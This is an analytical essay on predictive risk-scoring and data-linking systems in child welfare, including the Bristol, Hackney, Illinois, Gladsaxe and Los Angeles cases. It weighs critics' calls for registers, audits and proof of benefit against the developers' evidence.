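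These facts explain why councils linked records, but they don't fully explain why two of the councils added predictions. A council could claim the money by matching records to show that a family already met the criteria, and Manchester did this without scoring anyone. The best evidence of a closer connection between the funding and prediction is *Reducing youth crime and exploitation in Bristol* (2021), a blog post by Supporting Families, the programme's successor. It describes another tool for identifying young people, which Bristol launched in November 2019 with national programme funding.

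The claim that the systems leave out wider causes is partly right. If a council closes a youth club and several teenagers then commit offences, the database will contain the offences but probably not the closure. But the data do contain signs of poverty, such as the rent arrears, housing support and free school meals used in Bristol's exploitation models, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026). A risk model uses rent arrears to raise an individual child's score, but an analyst could instead add them up by neighbourhood to argue for more debt advice.

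Councils use linked data to study both individual families and whole areas. Bristol's managers wanted a "more strategic understanding of the city" as well as information about particular families. Manchester City Council's *Performance, research and intelligence privacy notice* describes neighbourhood profiles covering crime, health, unemployment and income. A council can therefore use the records to look for problems outside the family, although the Troubled Families money gave it a reason to focus on the family itself.

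The last step, from prevention to pre-emption, has the least support. Redden and her co-authors use "prevention" to mean dealing with the conditions that lead to harm, such as poverty, and "pre-emption" to mean stepping in with a particular family because something might happen, without asking why it might. The paper doesn't compare councils' work before and after the systems arrived, which it would need to do to show that they had moved from one to the other. Social workers also dealt with families one at a time long before anyone scored them, and a council cannot raise national benefit rates.

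The paper has better evidence for a simpler claim, that some councils cut early help they knew could keep families out of crisis because they needed the money for families already in one. Budget cuts could have led councils to do this without any software. Hackney council meant its alerts to support early help, and Liddicott told Community Care that a response to an alert might just involve making better use of the support a family already had.

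Evaluations of the Troubled Families Programme fit the argument a little better. An early independent review found no evidence of a significant impact. Early results from the second phase showed fewer children in care and fewer convictions and custodial sentences, but mixed results or no change in employment, health and school attendance. This is roughly what one would expect if work with individual families can avert some crises but does little about poverty. But these studies evaluated the whole programme, so they can't show what the data systems contributed.

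### What happened to the systems

Hackney dropped its pilot in 2019 because it had not "realised the expected benefits". The council blamed limited data of uneven quality. Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* puts the cost at £361,400 over four years, of which £91,400 came from an innovation programme run by London Councils. At Liddicott's figure of £50,000 a year, Hackney would have had to keep about seven children out of care for a year to cover the cost. The system did find seven children who would benefit from early help and whom the council had not known about, but needing early help is much less serious than needing to go into care.

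Users had reportedly judged 80 percent of the alerts valid, but a valid alert may be of little use if it concerns a family that staff already know. Xantura had originally designed the system to find families that social workers were not working with. After press coverage in 2018, its chief executive said the company was developing an approach that shared data only where a professional was already involved. This would protect privacy, but the system would find fewer families that staff did not already know.

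It is not clear whether the alerts changed anything for families. Community Care reported that the council had made early interventions in response to them. Later that year, the council told Hackney Citizen that the alerts did not prompt any action.

Bristol's scores lasted longer. The council added a model for criminal exploitation in 2019, then shut down both exploitation models in May 2023 after deciding that they were "not fit for operational use". The council had avoided depending on a company, but it still depended on the police. Wilding and Burgess trace the models' decline to a decision by the police, who wanted to use the same approach across five council areas. The police could not reach data sharing agreements with the other councils, so they stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on their own. Children whom staff considered vulnerable then disappeared from the results,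 and one worker complained that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring lower than burglars.

Social Finance, a nonprofit that reviewed the project in 2023, found that the shared records could "lead to timelier responses" but called the risk scores the "weakest element". It could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables, even though Bristol had built its own system partly so that staff would understand it. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept records of why they stopped using the models.

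Davies says that the scores did little harm because staff never relied on them, and that most of the children with the highest scores already had social workers or family workers. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who has studied the project since 2022, believes that the models seriously affected some young people. One worker, whose account falls somewhere between the two, used to spend a lot of time checking a list of 30 names but gradually gave up. Without better records, it is hard to say who is right about the effect on families.

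The database is still running, and schools use it through an app. Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol* describes automatic emails that tell staff about events such as domestic abuse in families they work with. The council still predicts which young people will be out of education, work and training after they leave school. Christine Townsend, who chairs its children's committee, says the council uses no other predictive analytics.

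At the February webinar, Redden was not sure whether Manchester's database was still in use. Manchester City Council's current privacy notice does not name the database but describes combining records so that front-line workers can understand the people they support. The council also forecasts demand for its services. The notice gives the council's public tasks as its legal basis and does not mention asking for consent, so Manchester may no longer differ from the other two councils in this respect.

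Redden also told the webinar that a system for finding children at risk of sexual exploitation had been cancelled for that use and "repurposed" to identify children likely to become criminalised. She said this was leading schools to exclude children wrongly. She didn't name the system, but Bristol's seems the most likely, because neither Hackney's nor Manchester's predicted exploitation. Hackney's is the only British child welfare system with a detailed case study in *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022).

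But Bristol's history doesn't quite match her description. More than two years before the sexual exploitation model closed, slides by Davies (2020) listed separate models for sexual exploitation, criminal exploitation and serious violence. The criminal exploitation model closed at the same time as the sexual exploitation model, so it can't have been a replacement.

A more likely explanation is that the database gained new uses while models were introduced and dropped. *Concern over Bristol schools' app use to monitor children* (Ames, 2023) reported in September 2023 that more than 100 schools were using the app, which showed staff a family's contact with the police. The campaign group Fair Trials had found that the app also sent alerts about pupils "at risk" of criminal activity, but it later took down its article after a complaint from Davies. The authorities replied in The Bristol Cable's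 *Police and council defend safeguarding app* that the app had helped to protect hundreds of children. Redden is right that data collected to protect children can be used for other purposes, but neither the Cable nor Wilding and Burgess describe a pupil whom a school wrongly excluded because of a score.

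## Whether predictive tools should be used at all

Bristol City Council scored young people without asking their parents, and nobody appears to have recorded why it stopped. Redden wants the public involved much earlier, while an agency can still decide not to have a tool. Her proposals, which Redden outlined in the 2020 review and has since expanded, come to this:

- Governments publish registers of the automated systems they use.
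- Agencies consult the public before adopting a tool, and the public can declare no-go areas.
- Affected families and social workers have a say in oversight.
- Auditors check the tool for as long as the agency uses it.
- The agency proves that the tool works and does no harm.

Redden takes the idea of auditing predictive tools from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. O'Neil would have auditors check the data, how the agency defines success, whom the model fails most often, its long-term effects, and whether its results feed back into later data.

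A developer could answer many of the criticisms in Redden's review by removing variables that stand in for poverty, publishing the model's weights and raising the threshold for flagging a family. But the agency would still have decided on its own to score families. Redden wants the debate about whether to use a predictive tool to happen before an agency adopts one, because contracts and momentum make a new system hard to abandon.

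Redden does not call for a general ban on predictive tools. In *Automating Public Services*, she and her colleagues write that they don't want to discourage innovation and that better use of data can improve services. They leave it to communities to decide where the tools should not be used, and cite 13 American cities that banned police use of facial recognition. At the CELCIS webinar in February 2026, Redden gave managers a list of things to check before choosing a tool, which suggests she does not reject all of them.

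It is less clear who "the public" is. Most residents will never meet a child welfare investigator, and after a child's death they may want more scoring, while parents who have been investigated may want none. Redden asks agencies to make a particular effort to involve the people with the most to lose, but she gives no rule for what happens if other residents outvote them.

Ordinary people can deal with at least the technical questions. In 2019 the Royal Society of Arts presented citizens' juries with a Durham police tool that predicted reoffending. Jurors questioned experts about its use of postcodes and debated whether 62 percent accuracy was good enough.

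Officials can also consult people without giving them a choice. Putnam-Hornstein told the webinar that Los Angeles County had more than two dozen meetings with community stakeholders, as well as meetings with workers and their union. She said the community meetings were for hearing concerns and explaining how the county would and would not use the model. Redden would want to know whether the people at these meetings could have rejected the model. The developers do give communities one kind of veto, since their models use another service's records only if the community has already agreed that caseworkers may see them.

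### What the cancelled systems show

Much of Redden's evidence for caution comes from agencies that gave up these systems. For *Automating Public Services*, her team searched news coverage and government documents in 2020 and asked experts for examples. The team found 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. It also interviewed 23 people and wrote 12 case studies, four each on policing, fraud detection and child welfare.

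In 31 of the 61 cases, officials doubted that the system was effective. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26 cases, critical media coverage in 24 and legal action in 19, and many cases involved several of these. The 19 legal action cases include nine in which city councils had passed bans. Only five of the systems were in child protection, while 32 were in policing and law, and about half of those 32 involved facial recognition.

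Of the four child welfare systems with case studies, only Illinois's had gone beyond a pilot. The state brought in a tool from Eckerd, the Florida nonprofit, in 2015 as part of its response to a rise in child deaths. Every night, the software scored each child named in a new hotline allegation from 1 to 100. The Chicago Tribune reported that the tool rated thousands of children as needing urgent protection, and gave 369 children under nine a "100 percent chance of death or serious injury" within two years. Nobody can predict that with certainty for 369 children, and checking the tool against past cases should have exposed the problem before any caseworker saw an alert.

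The tool also failed to predict two deaths that became public controversies. The state's records on both cases contained errors, and its database often did not connect investigations of siblings. A new director let the contract lapse in December 2017. The agency had awarded the contract without competitive bidding, so the tool's accuracy was probably not the only reason for ending it.

The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe never used its predictive model. Officials planned to combine 44 indicators, including parents' unemployment, mental illness, divorce and missed dental appointments, to find children who might need help before they showed any problems. Gladsaxe and two other municipalities asked for an exemption from the law in 2017, and the government decided instead to change the law for all 98 municipalities. It also made early detection part of a plan to rid Denmark of what it called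 "ghettos" by 2030. Academics, politicians and members of the public objected. Then someone stole a municipal computer holding data on 20,000 residents, which was unrelated to the model but hurt the proposal's chances. The government shelved the proposal in December 2018.

Thomas Berlin Hovmand, a senior official in Gladsaxe, had wanted a small project with outside reviewers, so that politicians would have some experience to base their decision on. He asked whether the municipality didn't also have an ethical obligation to help these families if it could. The cancellation spared Danish families from mass scoring, but it also means, as in New Zealand, nobody knows whether the model would have helped.

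The 61 cancellations do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems governments were using. Sixty-one would be most of 100 systems but only about 1 percent of 6,000. Even for English children's services there was only a rough guess. Michael Sanders wrote in *We need to talk about machine learning* that he believed around ten councils were using machine learning to identify risky cases.

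The count of 61 is incomplete too, as Redden and her colleagues acknowledge, because an agency can drop a system quietly. Their method probably also affected the reasons for cancellation they found. Journalists and campaigners write about systems they object to, so a search that relies partly on their work will find those more easily than a tool that a manager simply stopped paying for. Criticism and media coverage may therefore be less common among cancelled systems in general than among these 61.

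Whether a tool was cancelled also doesn't show whether it worked. Australia's "robodebt" system sent people thousands of incorrect debt notices and stayed in use for years, while Gladsaxe's model was cancelled before it could fail. Putnam-Hornstein told the webinar that every jurisdiction she and Vaithianathan had worked with was still using and expanding their tools. This can only be true of tools that went into service, because New Zealand turned down a model from a team Vaithianathan led. An agency might also keep a tool that does nothing for children.

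### Testing the demand for proof

In the 2022 study, Redden and her colleagues wrote that agencies should show they had investigated the possible harms and that the change was effective. At the webinar, she set a stricter standard, saying agencies must prove that their systems "will not cause harm". No way of choosing which families to investigate could meet that standard, including a screener with a paper checklist. The 2022 standard is demanding, but agencies could meet it.

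Even then, an agency can't show that a tool makes children safer until some workers have used it. It could address this by testing the model on old cases and then running a small trial. Redden seems to accept this approach, because the 2022 study praises the German state of Baden-Württemberg for testing predictive policing for four years, inviting an outside review and then deciding against it.

In England, the research centre What Works for Children's Social Care carried out such a test of prediction, working with four local authorities to build models for eight outcomes (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, *Machine learning in children's services*, 2021). At points where a social worker had to decide whether to intervene and how strongly, the models had to predict whether the case would escalate later. After 18 months, none of them could do so accurately, according to Knowledge Hub's *What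 Works for Children's Social Care (WWCSC) report* (2020).

Rights for Children's campaign page *Bad decisions* says the best model missed four-fifths of the children at risk and "wrongly flagged" three in five of those who were not thought to need help. The second figure is almost certainly the share of flags that were false alarms. Taken literally, it would mean the model flagged 60 percent of the children who were fine and only 20 percent of those at risk, which is worse than chance.

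Suppose 100 of 1,000 children are at risk. A model with these error rates would flag 50 children, 20 of them at risk, and miss the other 80 at-risk children. Picking 50 children at random would find about five who were at risk. The model would be better than chance, but a council that relied on it would miss most of the children at risk.

Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that Sanders, the centre's executive director, concluded it was now up to anyone who says predictive analytics works to publish the evidence openly. Redden cites this to support her own argument. She also recommends the project to councils as a test of whether the tools led to better outcomes, but its findings are about how well the models predicted. A mediocre model might still improve outcomes by helping a worker notice something they would otherwise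 overlook, and an accurate one might not improve them if workers ignore it.

### The Los Angeles pilot

The developers' best answer to the demand for proof comes from Los Angeles County. In August 2021, three of its 19 regional offices began using alerts about the riskiest investigations. After the hotline sends a report for investigation, a model scores it from 1 to 10. The supervisor gets an email if the report scores 10, which puts it in the top tenth, and involves a child aged ten or younger. Supervisors there can have 20 to 40 investigations open at once, and the alerts show them which ones need closer supervision.

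Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026) report in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* that, in tests, 57 percent of the children the model ranked in the top tenth for risk entered foster care within two years, compared with 8 percent of the others. If the model flagged that top tenth, 43 percent of the flags would be false alarms, and it would miss 59 percent of the children who entered care. Both error rates are lower than those in the English pilots, though the pilots predicted different outcomes and the Los Angeles model had far more cases to learn from. The model's area under the curve was 83 percent, which the developers wrongly describe as the share of test cases it got right.

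In the three pilot offices, the rate of deaths and near-deaths in the months after a flagged investigation was 23 percent lower than after investigations in other offices that the model also rated as high risk, but for which supervisors received no alert. The Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) announced the results in September 2024. Its *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* reports that the analysis ran to December 2023 and found no increase in racial disparities.

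In *Researching AI Applications in Child Welfare*, his webinar slides with Redden, the computer scientist Shion Guha argues that risk models often learn how agencies intervene rather than which children are in danger. The Los Angeles model learned from foster placements, so if its alerts did reduce deaths, that would suggest such a model can still direct attention to children in physical danger.

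But the comparison is weaker than the number of families might suggest. Whole offices received the alerts, so anything else that changed in those three offices, such as the arrival of a good manager, could have affected every family there. If the county chose the offices at random, analysts could check how many of the 969 possible sets of three would show a gap this large. If it chose them for other reasons, analysts would need to show that death rates in the pilot offices had followed the same trend as elsewhere before 2021. For a later pilot, the county chose offices partly for "leadership readiness". In their summary, the developers call the result statistically significant but don't give the number of deaths, a margin of error or earlier rates.

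The alerts also came with extra help. Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification One Year Update* (2022) stresses that the model was part of a wider effort to support high-stakes investigations and involve community partners sooner. Early figures showed more staff contacts in the pilot offices and more conversations with people who knew the family. This extra attention, rather than the alerts, may have protected children, and supervisors might have chosen the right families for it without a model. A useful comparison would have been an office that gave the same attention to cases its supervisors picked themselves.

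The county carried out the analysis with the Children's Data Network, which Putnam-Hornstein co-directs, so an independent study would help. There may still be time for one, because fifteen more offices joined in stages between June 2025 and April 2026, and the last was due to start in late summer. Researchers could check whether deaths fell in each office after it started using the alerts, although such deaths are rare and the gaps between stages are short. From now on, Los Angeles has no office without the alerts to use as a comparison.

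Since July 2025, three of the county's offices have also used the model for nearly the opposite purpose, reviewing low-scoring investigations to see whether they can safely close them early or refer the family to a community service. In the first five months, 378 of 2,005 investigations qualified for review based on their scores and some other criteria. Staff in all three offices said that some of these were neglect reports that clearly needed investigating, usually about families with so little history on file that the model gave them a low score. Staff read the caller's account before closing any investigation, so they could catch such cases.

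A resident could reasonably accept extra supervision for high-scoring families but object to using a score to help close a neglect report. For residents to declare no-go areas, an agency would need to consult them about each use of a model, including uses the agency proposes years later.

### Records without scores

At the webinar, Redden suggested a simpler alternative. Social workers need information quickly, she said, and an agency can provide it without a risk assessment. She gave Manchester's database as an example.

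The developers disagreed. Putnam-Hornstein said some states and workers resist taking in records from other services unless they also get tools for using them. Vaithianathan, who thinks too much information makes decisions worse, favours a score alongside a short selection of facts. Redden replied that Manchester's database had never given workers everything. The law limited what it could contain, and the council had designed it around what caseworkers needed in high-risk situations.

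The two sides are closer than they sounded, because both want someone to select the useful part of the record. They disagree about whether to add a prediction. Putnam-Hornstein gave the example of a supervisor who told her that the Los Angeles tool provides in one click what used to take 41. This example helps Redden, because a good summary page could save those clicks without predicting anything.

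A score has a clearer advantage when a supervisor has 30 open investigations and time to look closely at three. With only summaries, she would have to read all 30 to choose which to review first. A simple rule, such as flagging every family with a baby and three earlier reports, might also work, and an agency should test one before paying for a model.

Neither side has the evidence to settle this. Redden bases her support for the Manchester approach on interviews about how the database helped workers, which give little evidence of what happened to children. No team in the Colorado trial received only a short summary, so the trial doesn't show whether a summary would have worked as well as a score. A better trial would give some teams the usual records, some a summary, and some a summary with a score.

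Putnam-Hornstein ended by saying that the most important question about these tools is "compared to what". Vaithianathan complained that agencies have used paper risk assessments for 20 years without anyone questioning their accuracy or bias. She exaggerates, but her point is fair against critics who examine only the new tools. Redden's demands for audits and proof would make just as much sense for paper assessments. Paper assessments aren't the only possible comparison, though, since Hackney could have spent the money for its pilot on family support workers.

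### How far governments have published registers

Redden's other proposals depend on public registers of such systems, because people can't object to a system they have never heard of. When the 2022 study came out, Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York already had registers and France was preparing one. The UK had launched a transparency standard in November 2021. Canada's federal government introduced its first AI register in November 2025.

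A federal register is of limited use for child welfare in Canada because provinces run most of the services. Guha said in the webinar that many Canadian children's aid societies had been asked to use products such as ChatGPT or Copilot when making decisions about children. In Ontario these societies work for the province, so a register of federal systems would not cover their use of these products.

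Redden said in February that the UK government had committed to a register but was not fully keeping that commitment. The national record did not give the Department for Education a clear picture of children's services, since officials had to ask in March what councils were using.

Supporters of a register want each entry to include a tool's datasets and variables, its intended use and the results of audits. With that information, a local newspaper or a parents' group could challenge the tool without years of freedom of information requests.
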